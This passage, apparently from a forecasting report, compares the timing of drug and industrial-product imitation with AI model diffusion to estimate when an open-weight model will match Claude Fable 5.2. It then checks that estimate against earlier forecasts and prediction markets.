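| 1990–1994 | 3.0 years | 92% | 45% |
| 1995–1998 | 1.2 years | 96% | 67% |

The medians leave out two classes from the 1970s with gaps of about 20 years. The average time between the second and third drugs in a class also fell, from 13.4 years for classes that began in the 1960s to 2.5 years for those that began in the 1990s.

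DiMasi and Paquette also fitted straight lines to the waits, which fell by two to four years per decade. All four lines reach zero between 2000 and 2012 if extended, so a forecaster could not have relied on them for long. Lags between AI developers also cannot keep shrinking at a steady rate.

A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so a company whose drug arrives a year after a rival's must have started long before the rival's approval. DiMasi and Paquette conclude that drug companies race one another, and that the drug later called the breakthrough is the one that finished first. Sometimes that drug was not the first in its class to enter human trials. In 1997, two fertility hormones, Gonal-F and Follistim, won approval on the same day.

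DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, reached the same conclusion using development and patent filing histories. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, a later analysis from the same research centre at Tufts University found that 90% of follow-on drugs from 2005–2011 had started human trials, or applied to start them, before the first drug was approved.

The drug industry has an interest in this conclusion, because critics call follow-on drugs wasteful imitations. It partly funds the Tufts centre and helped pay for the 2011 study. The recent figures are also exaggerated, because DiMasi and Paquette stopped counting in 2003. A company that began work only after seeing a drug approved in 1997 would probably have needed until 2007 or later to win its own approval, so the follow-on drugs they could observe in the newest classes were bound to be early starters. They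 reply that few firms would bother to enter a class so late. The classes from 1985–1989 are a fairer test, because late starters had at least 14 years to appear. In those classes, two-thirds of the follow-on drugs were already in human trials.

Closed AI developers race each other in the same way. For example, Google matched an OpenAI model after two weeks. Withholding a model therefore slows a rival only to the extent that the rival would have learned from it.

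Follow-on drugs can also be better than the original. About a third received a priority rating, which the FDA gives to drugs that seem to improve on existing treatment. But few companies enter each class. The median class had three drugs, including the first, and 69% had four or fewer.

Prices fall much less with follow-on drugs than with generics. DiMasi and Paquette cite a study of 20 follow-on drugs launched between 1995 and 1999. On average, these drugs cost 26% less than the price leader in their class and 14% less than the class average, but 35% of them cost at least as much as the class average.

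### Biosimilars

Chemists can synthesise an ordinary drug and check that a copy has the same molecule. Biologics are much larger molecules grown in living cells, and the cells' genetic make-up, their nutrients and the purification steps all affect the product. The maker keeps most of these details secret, so even a rival that knows the formula has to invent its own process. Monge and Thai (2025) explain in *Competition in the U.S. Therapeutic Biologics Market* that the rival cannot make an identical molecule. It instead makes a biosimilar, a close copy with no clinically meaningful differences. An AI follower is in a similar position, because it can study a model's answers but not the training that produced them.

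Because a biosimilar's molecule differs slightly from the original's, regulators have often wanted evidence from patients as well as blood tests. *Samsung Bioepis' Keytruda biosimilar demonstrates equivalence in global Phase 3 trial* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company tested its copy of the cancer drug in a trial of 555 lung cancer patients in 14 countries. After 24 weeks, the shares of patients responding to the copy and to the original were equivalent. A generic maker usually needs only a few dozen healthy volunteers.

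Monge and Thai set biosimilars beside ordinary generics:

| | Generics | Biosimilars |
|---|---|---|
| Time to develop | 2–3 years | 7–9 years |
| Cost to develop | $2 million–$10 million | $100 million–$300 million |
| Discount of the first copy | 40% (median) | 5–25% |
| Copies' share of sales after one year | About 75% | At most 40% |
| Copies' share of sales after three years | 90% | 52% on average, from under 15% to 80% |

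Copies win customers slowly partly because a pharmacist generally can't replace a biologic with its biosimilar unless the doctor agrees.

High costs also keep many companies out. Congress created a short approval route for biosimilars in 2010, and the first one went on sale in 2015. By mid-2025, only 12 of the 62 American biologics without patent protection had a biosimilar on the market. Companies were developing biosimilars only for products with annual sales above $1 billion. *Reconceiving orphan drug market exclusivity as a conditional public-law entitlement* describes a Dutch study of drugs for rare diseases, in which eight of nine biologics had no biosimilar, while 39% of the conventional drugs had no generic.

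Jensen and Tichy (2026), in *Bridging the Divide*, found that only four of 23 biologics losing their patents between 2025 and 2029 had biosimilars in development. They drew the 23 from a list of products on which development had stalled, so the share of all biologics with biosimilars in development is probably higher. Still, 13 of the 23 had American sales above $250 million in 2024, the top of the study's cost range for a biosimilar.

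The few biologics that attract copies attract several. Pearce IP's *Samsung Bioepis Publishes Q3/2026 US Biosimilar Market Report* (2026) counts 96 approved biosimilars of 21 molecules by June 2026, an average of between four and five each. Of the 96, 71 had gone on sale.

Biosimilars often arrive late even when they are ready. Humira, an arthritis drug sold in the United States since 2003, faced its first American biosimilars in 2023. The FDA approved the first biosimilar of another immune drug, ustekinumab, in October 2023, but its maker did not launch it until January 2025. Five competitors followed by the end of March. These clustered launches suggest that patents or legal settlements set the date, as they do for generics.

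Prices fall slowly at first. On average they dropped 52% within five years of the first biosimilar's launch, and by up to 77% in the oldest markets, according to BioPharma Boardroom's *Samsung Bioepis Releases First Quarter 2026 U.S. Biosimilar Market Report* (2026). Samsung Bioepis (2026) found that biosimilars of denosumab, a bone drug, had list prices 6% to 86% below the original's. Developers of open-weight AI models also set very different discounts.

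### Copied industrial products

Most industrial products have weaker legal protection than drugs, and in that respect they are closer to AI. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield summarises his 1981 study with Schwartz and Wagner, which covered 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the researchers used the original firm's estimates of what imitation would take.

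On average, imitators spent 65% as much as the original firm and took 70% as long, counting from the start of their own research to their product's launch. But for half the products, imitation took either less than 40% as long as the original development or longer than it. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, often because the original firm had know-how that wasn't in its patents.

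Patents often did little to slow imitation. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and for about half of the innovations, firms believed that patents had delayed imitators by no more than a few months. A patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, though the increase was about 30% for drugs and 7% for electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products, the firms thought a patent would have made imitation easier by forcing them to reveal a secret.

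In a separate study of 100 American firms, Mansfield (1985) found that rivals typically learned of a company's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and of the details of a new product within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found longer delays using citations. The most common lag before one firm cited another was 3.3 years for published science and 4.8 years for technology. But a firm may know of a rival's work long before citing it.

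Mansfield's two studies together show how imitation can turn into a race. Suppose the original takes D months to develop, a rival learns of the project L months after it began, and the rival then needs 0.7 × D months. If the rival starts at once, the wait between the two launches is

L + 0.7D − D = L − 0.3D

If L is 15 months and a product takes three years to develop, the rival launches about four months after the original. For a five-year product, the formula gives minus three months, which means the rival finishes first. These are averages from different samples, so the calculation is only illustrative. But it shows why, in a field with long projects and frequent leaks, rivals can launch soon after the original even though copying takes years.

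Frontier models take less time to develop than most drugs, so leaks on Mansfield's timescale might come too late to help rivals. But a rival can test the model itself from the day of its release, so L cannot be much longer than D, and the wait is at most about 0.7 × D.

The wait for a new product's first competitors has shortened across industry as a whole. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the commercial introduction of 46 major products and the arrival of the first competitors. It fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986, or by half roughly every 23 years. The four causes they give, as summarised by DiMasi and Paquette, also apply to AI: skilled workers changed jobs more often, technical information spread faster, foreign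 firms became possible competitors and markets grew.

### Scoring the groups

The next table scores each group on how many of the five features of AI diffusion it shares. A "yes" earns one point and a "partly" earns half a point.

| Feature | Ordinary generics | Follow-on drugs | Biosimilars | Industrial products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel development | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Secret methods | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
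| Costly copying | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inexact copies | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Original keeps improving | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Total | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Some of these scores are debatable, and changing one could put biosimilars or industrial products level with follow-on drugs. The low score for generics is much less debatable. No group scores well on the last feature. Drug companies release new versions, such as under-the-skin injections of the cancer drugs Rituxan and Herceptin, but not as quickly as AI companies do. The leading AI model typically loses first place after about eight weeks.

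Adding up points also treats every feature as equally important, and the list leaves some out. Legal dates delay generics and biosimilars but not follow-on drugs or most industrial products, which is a reason to trust the comparisons with follow-on drugs and industrial products more. No group contains anything like an open-weight release, so follow-on drugs are a better guide to closed rivals than to open models.

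A prediction for AI requires expressing each group's waits relative to the original's development time. The table below assumes a frontier model takes 12 months to develop and a drug 10 to 15 years. The range for industrial products covers the middle half of Mansfield's sample. For biosimilars, the lag is the time needed to make a copy, counted from the original's release, because AI has no patent period to wait out. The generic row shows the lag with and without the patent period.

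| Group | Predicted lag | Number of copies | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generics | 10–16 months, or 2–4 months without legal protection | About 3 in small markets, nearly 10 in large ones | Down about 40% with one copy and 80% with four |
| Follow-on drugs | 1–2 months | 2 in the typical class | 14–26% below existing products |
| Biosimilars | 6–11 months | None for most products, 4 or 5 for the most lucrative | Down 5–25% at first, about half later |
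| Industrial products | 5–12 months, 8 on average | At least 1 for most products | No figures |

### Why known AI lags cannot choose the group

Other developers have typically matched a leading AI model in about three months, and open-weight models have done so in about seven. Industrial products, at eight months in the table, look like a good match for open models, but similar timing alone may not make them the right comparison group.

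It would be circular to choose industrial products because they give about eight months and then use them to predict that the next model will go unmatched for about eight months. The prediction would come from the AI record, and Mansfield's 48 products would only make it look as if independent evidence supported it.

Which group matches also depends on the assumed development time of 12 months. If a frontier model takes 24 months to develop, the comparison with follow-on drugs gives a predicted lag of two to four months, which fits closed rivals well. The comparison with industrial products gives about 17 months, which fits neither kind of follower. Outsiders rarely know when work on a model began, so a forecaster could pick a development time that makes almost any group fit.

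A forecaster can avoid circular reasoning by choosing a comparison group for its features, before looking at the waits, and then testing it on something not used to choose it. One such test is how much the waits vary relative to their average. For the 18 drug classes that began in 1995–1998, the wait for a second drug averaged 1.8 years, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. For American generics, the standard deviation was about a quarter of the average. The 15 completed waits for any other AI developer to match a leader averaged 86 days, with a standard deviation of 82 days, so they vary about as much, relative to their average, as the waits for follow-on drugs.

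This suggests that follow-on drugs are a better guide than generics to closed rivals, although GPT-4's 338-day wait strongly affects the result. Without that wait, the standard deviation is about two-thirds of the average. For the 11 completed waits for an open-weight match, the standard deviation is about half the average, which puts open models between the two drug groups.

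## Turning past lags into a forecast

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it was the leading closed model in early December. Forecasting when an open-weight model will equal it requires defining an event that anyone can check, choosing a set of past lags, and turning those lags into probabilities.

### The event and its test

The event is the first day anyone can download an open-weight model that scores at least as high as Fable 5.2 on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. According to Raschka, Fable 5.2 scored 368 points on 3 December, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337.

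The company's better-known Intelligence Index would be a poor measure because its tests keep changing. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5, which dropped three tests, added two and upgraded three more. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version and 12 points behind on the new one. The company launched the Progress Index the same day to follow capability over time on one continuous scale.

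The event also needs a defined release date, and the forecast uses the day the weights are published. Kimi K3.1 Pro already had a score on 27 October, but Moonshot did not publish its weights until 4 November. Between those dates, the best downloadable model scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, compared with Kimi's 46.

The test doesn't account for cost, although cost affects the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Fable 5.2 at $26.54 per task, the most expensive of 73 models. A follower could close part of the gap by letting its model work longer.

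### A curve from the AI record

Nobody has published a list of waits on the Progress Index, so the forecast is based on Epoch AI's May table, which uses a different index. Of the 17 leading models in that table, 11 were matched by an open-weight model after 71 to 497 days, and six were still unmatched after 35 to 191 days.

A Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, fits such data with only two numbers:

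S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

S(t) is the chance that a model is still unmatched t days after its release, λ sets the typical wait, and k sets how the hazard rate changes with time. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1.

The fit chooses the values of k and λ that make the observed waits most probable. A completed wait counts with the probability of ending when it did, and an unfinished one with the probability of lasting at least that long. For any given k, this leads to

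λ = (sum of tᵏ over all 17 waits ÷ 11)^(1/k)

The six unfinished waits add to the sum but not to the 11, so they lengthen the estimate. The best fit has k = 2.3 and λ = 260 days, which puts the monthly chance of a match at about 4% two months after release and about 20% at seven months. That rise makes sense if followers need time to train a model.

Setting S(t) to 0.5 gives the median wait:

260 × (ln 2)^(1/2.3) = 260 × 0.853 = 222 days

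Setting it to 0.9 and 0.1 gives the ends of the 80% range, 98 and 374 days. Counting from 9 November 2026, the median date is 19 June 2027 and the range is 15 February to 18 November 2027. Fable 5.2 has gone its first 26 days without a match, but this barely changes the forecast because, on the curve, the chance of a match that early was only 0.5%.

Leaving out the six unfinished waits would have lowered the median to about 203 days. Leaving out GPT-4, whose 497-day wait is by far the longest, lowers the median to about 195 days and narrows the range to roughly 117 to 271 days. The upper end of the range is therefore much less certain than the median.

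The later evidence is broadly consistent with the curve. If Kimi K3's preliminary Epoch score holds, the three waits that its release ended averaged 217 days. On the Progress Index itself, Fable 5 went unmatched for at most 148 days, and the curve puts about a quarter of waits below 148 days.

### A check from the score gap

The Progress Index gives a rough second estimate that doesn't use past waits. Fable 5 scored between 323 and 336, since it had reached Amazon Ergo's level but not Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Fable 5.2 came out 153 days later and scored 368, so the closed frontier gained 32 to 45 points in that time. An open model would have to score 31 points higher than Kimi to match Fable 5.2.

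Moonshot has released its flagship weights at fairly regular intervals. From Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 to K3.1 Pro a year later, the gaps were 82, 83, 98 and 100 days, if K3's weights came out on the promised date. If the next two gaps fall within the same range, the next release would come between 25 January and 12 February 2027, and the one after that between 17 April and 23 May.

At the closed frontier's pace, the earlier of those releases would gain 17 to 29 points and fall short. The later one would gain 34 to 59 points and pass Fable 5.2 four to nine weeks before the curve's median date. This estimate assumes that Moonshot keeps its schedule and improves as fast as Anthropic, and that nobody else passes Fable 5.2 first. It is still a reason to think the curve's median is a little late.

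### The same forecast from drug data

The next table repeats the forecast with other reference classes. The figures for industrial products again use an assumed development time of 12 months for a frontier model.

| Reference class | Median wait | Range | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for leading AI models | 222 days | 98–374 days (80%) | June 2027 |
| Copied industrial products | About 8 months | 5–12 months (middle half) | July 2027 |
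| Generic drugs, raw waits | 13.5 years | 8.9–18.1 years (80%) | May 2040 |
| Generic drugs, shape only | 294 days | 117 days to never (80%) | August 2027 |

The third row applies US market exclusivity periods for drugs, which average about 13.5 years with a standard deviation of 3.6 years, to Fable 5.2 without adjustment. The result is absurd. If AI models took this long to match, a leading model would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being matched within 497 days, but all 11 leaders released before November 2025 were matched within that time.

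The last row uses only the shape of the drug curve, which levels off because a share p of products is never copied. The Weibull curve from the AI record describes the lags for the rest. In the study of 199 American drugs with modification patents, 64 had no generic, which gives p = 32%. The median rises from 222 days to 294, and the range has no upper end because the chance of no match never falls to 10%.

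Market size greatly affects p. All 17 British ingredients with above-average sales got a generic, but that doesn't prove that the chance of failure is zero. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives p = 1/19, or about 5%. With this value, the median is 229 days and the range ends at 416.

Fable 5.2 is lucrative, which favours the 5% figure. But lucrative drugs attract copiers because the copiers share in the revenue, whereas developers who give their weights away mostly have other motives. The AI record is consistent with a value between 5% and 32%. If 32% of leading models were never matched, the chance of 11 matches in a row would be 1.4%. However, those matches came from only six open-weight releases, and the chance of six successes in a row would be about 10%.

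An open model that passes any later leader also passes Fable 5.2, so Fable 5.2 will stay unmatched for good only if open-weight releases stop advancing. The funding trouble that Interconnects predicts for Chinese developers could stop them. If it began in December, the effects would appear in their models between March and September 2027, the same months in which the curve places the match.

### Mixing two classes

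A forecaster who thinks both classes have something to offer can give each a weight and average the curves:

S(t) = w × S_AI(t) + (1 − w) × S_drug(t)

Here S_drug is the drug-shaped curve with p = 32%. Suppose the AI record gets a weight of 75%. One year after release, the AI curve puts the chance of no match at 11.3% and the drug-shaped curve puts it at 39.7%, so the mixture gives

0.75 × 11.3% + 0.25 × 39.7% = 18.4%

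The percentages have to be averaged at each date. Averaging the two medians would give a different and wrong answer.

| Weight on drug-shaped class | Median wait | 80% range | Chance of no match within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 222 days | 98–374 days | 11% |
| 25% | 234 days | 102–466 days | 18% |
| 50% | 249 days | 106 days to never | 25% |
| 100% | 294 days | 117 days to never | 40% |

Raising the weight from zero to 25% delays the median by only 12 days but delays the upper end of the range by three months. Above a weight of about 31%, the range has no upper end.

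Raw drug waits are much riskier in a mixture. Giving them a weight of only 15% raises the median only to 247 days, but it raises the top of the 80% range from about a year to about 12 years. Reporting the median alone would hide the error in the forecast.

The 25% weight is a defensible judgment. It implies that about 8% of leading models would never be matched, which is consistent with the 11 matches so far. At that weight, the median forecast for when Fable 5.2 will be matched is 1 July 2027, with an 80% range of 19 February 2027 to 18 February 2028. The estimate from the score gap would justify moving the median a few weeks earlier.

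The forecast should change as time passes without a match. If no open model has matched Fable 5.2 by 9 May 2027, the median forecast date moves from 1 July to about 25 August. If none has by 9 November 2027, the chance that none ever will rises from 8% to 44%. As with drugs, the longer a model goes unmatched after the usual wait, the more likely it is that nobody will ever match it.

### Statistical traps

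The calculations treat the 11 completed waits as independent, but only six releases ended them. If a forecaster counts one wait per release, the usual large-sample formula gives a range of about 170 to 290 days for the median. That range does not include uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

Leading models also often come out close together. GPT-5.3 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro were released within 28 days of one another, so one strong open release could match all three on the same day. The three similar lags could then be mistaken for independent evidence of how long a match takes. The match for Fable 5.2 will also fall on some developer's release day, so a delay of a week or two in that developer's schedule could push the match back by the same amount.

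Forecasting from lags measured backwards from successful followers is a more tempting mistake, because analysts publish these lags more often. Raschka lists lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Their median of 95 days would put the match for Fable 5.2 on 12 February 2027, but the mixed forecast gives less than a one-in-ten chance of a match by then. A lag at release is shorter than the time to match because it counts from a later model.

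Backward measures also leave out lags that have not ended yet. In the summer of 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, open models had not caught up with OpenAI's o1 models after 11 months. A measure based on follower releases would omit that lag until an open model caught up. yaroslavvb's record of open-weight lags, which range from 2.2 to 9.8 months, uses only the 23 of 324 releases that beat every earlier open model.

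*How far behind are open models?* distinguishes how long ago closed models could do what today's open models can do from when open models will match today's best closed ones. The second question is more interesting, but we can only answer the first from today's open models. The analysis dates each gap to the open model's release, so closed models that have not yet been matched can't distort comparisons with earlier years. This is a sound way to compare gaps over time, but a forecast still has to include the unmatched models.

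The same analysis warns of a winner's curse. The first model to cross a threshold has often scored above its ability by luck, so followers take longer to match its score than its ability. Closed models may benefit more from this, since testers usually evaluate more of them.

The most serious mistake may be choosing an index after seeing the results. On 27 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, with 67%. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster could use the first test to argue that open models had caught up, or either of the others to argue that they hadn't. Fixing the Progress Index in advance prevents this, but that index may still be wrong for some purposes.

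### How earlier forecasts fared

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 22 June 2026) plotted how far open-weight models had trailed closed ones on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and extending a straight line through the points gave a forecast of zero lag around 3 December 2026, a date that has now passed.

Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not believe his own headline and repeated the analysis on the 18 benchmarks and indexes that Artificial Analysis made available. The average lag across them stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Open models' lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other tests it had grown moderately.

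Raschka happened to publish his measurements on 3 December. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind, so the trend line had failed, though it was closer on the Intelligence Index, which Dborin used, than the 93-day lag implies. The gap on the old version of that index fell from 9 points in June to 3 by October, and the line was heading for zero. Then Artificial Analysis replaced the tests, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on version 5, 19 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lines fitted to follow-on drugs also reached zero when extended, and they were no better as a guide to the long run.

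In the same month, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about the use of AI, forecast that open models would be 8 to 12 months behind, while the technology writer Ramez Naam forecast a lag of about four months. The available measurements of the lag span the range between these two forecasts.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Progress Index, best open-weight model, 3 December | 3 months behind |
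| Progress Index, wait for a match to Fable 5 | At most 5 months |
| Progress Index, best American open-weight model, 3 December | 6 months behind |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity estimate, October | 6–7 months behind |
| CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April | 8 months behind |
| Private benchmarks in the 17-benchmark analysis | 8–10 months behind |

On general indexes, Naam was nearly right and Mollick was far too pessimistic about open models, but Mollick was closer on tests with secret questions. Dborin's flat average of just under five months, which he offered as a correction to his own headline, was a reasonable guess for general ability and didn't require a trend.

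A newer trend forecast will soon face a similar test. According to Cloutier and colleagues, open models match the first closed model of each era in half the time of the era before, most recently in 4.8 months. Another halving would give 2.4 months, so if Fable 5.2 turned out to be the first model of a new era, an open model would match it around 21 January 2027. Under the mixed forecast, the chance of a match by then is about 5%, so a match that early would be strong evidence for the halving trend and against the curve.

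### Forecasting platforms

Forecasting sites have mostly posed questions about whether open models will reach the frontier, and seldom about how long they will take. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) covered several years at once and drew 126 forecasters on Metaculus, where people submit probabilities and are scored for accuracy. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and the site annulled the question for 2026.

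The Metaculus question's yes for 2025 depended heavily on its wording. On 1 January 2025, DeepSeek-V3 had 133.1 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and OpenAI's o1 had 142.8. That gap of almost ten points is wider than the average of eight that Epoch AI found in the first five months of 2026. The question must have used a much looser test than equality with the leader, so its result is little help in forecasting when a model will be matched.

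Two questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, are more directly relevant. In *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced*, one of a set by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, traders forecast how long the delay will be in 2027. Its rules define the delay well, as the time between when a broad audience can use the closed model and when anyone can download an open model that scores at least as high on average across a diverse range of benchmarks.

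Its background note is less reliable. It describes a fairly constant delay of 24 months since GPT-2 and gives GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B as the latest example, but those two models came out 497 days apart, or a little over 16 months. A forecaster relying on the note would have started with a figure about 50% longer than the true one and more than three times the median wait in Epoch AI's table.

*Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* asks whether the best open-weight model will be within 7 percentage points of the best model on that set of science questions at the end of 2026. The gap was 8.3 points when the question opened, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 59.4% and Llama 3.1 405B at 51.1%. An old snapshot of this thinly traded prediction market shows a 49% chance of a yes. The test's maximum score favours a yes, because both models may score close to it even if the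 open-weight model is many months behind.

FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, considered a harder event and estimated a 13% chance that an open-weight model will be the single top model on a major general leaderboard for at least a quarter of 2027 (91 days). It gave a 35–45% chance that one will lead even briefly. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that an open model that took the lead would have about a one-in-three chance of leading for at least 91 days in total.

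That one-in-three chance is plausible. FutureSearch cites a median lead of about seven weeks. If a leader had the same chance of losing its place each week, about 28% of leads would last at least 91 days (13 weeks), and an open model could also reach 91 days through several shorter leads. But competition among the closed labs has sped up. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with 120 days in the reasoning era and 213 days before that.

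The 35–45% estimate is harder to accept because, by FutureSearch's own account, no open-weight model had ever held first place outright on a broad index. Applying the rule of succession to four calendar years without a case, from 2023 to 2026, gives a chance of one in six. Using that figure instead of 40% lowers the chance of a 91-day lead from 13% to about 5%.

Both numbers are consistent with the forecast for Fable 5.2. An open model can match Fable 5.2 in the summer of 2027 without leading the index, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will probably have released better models by then.
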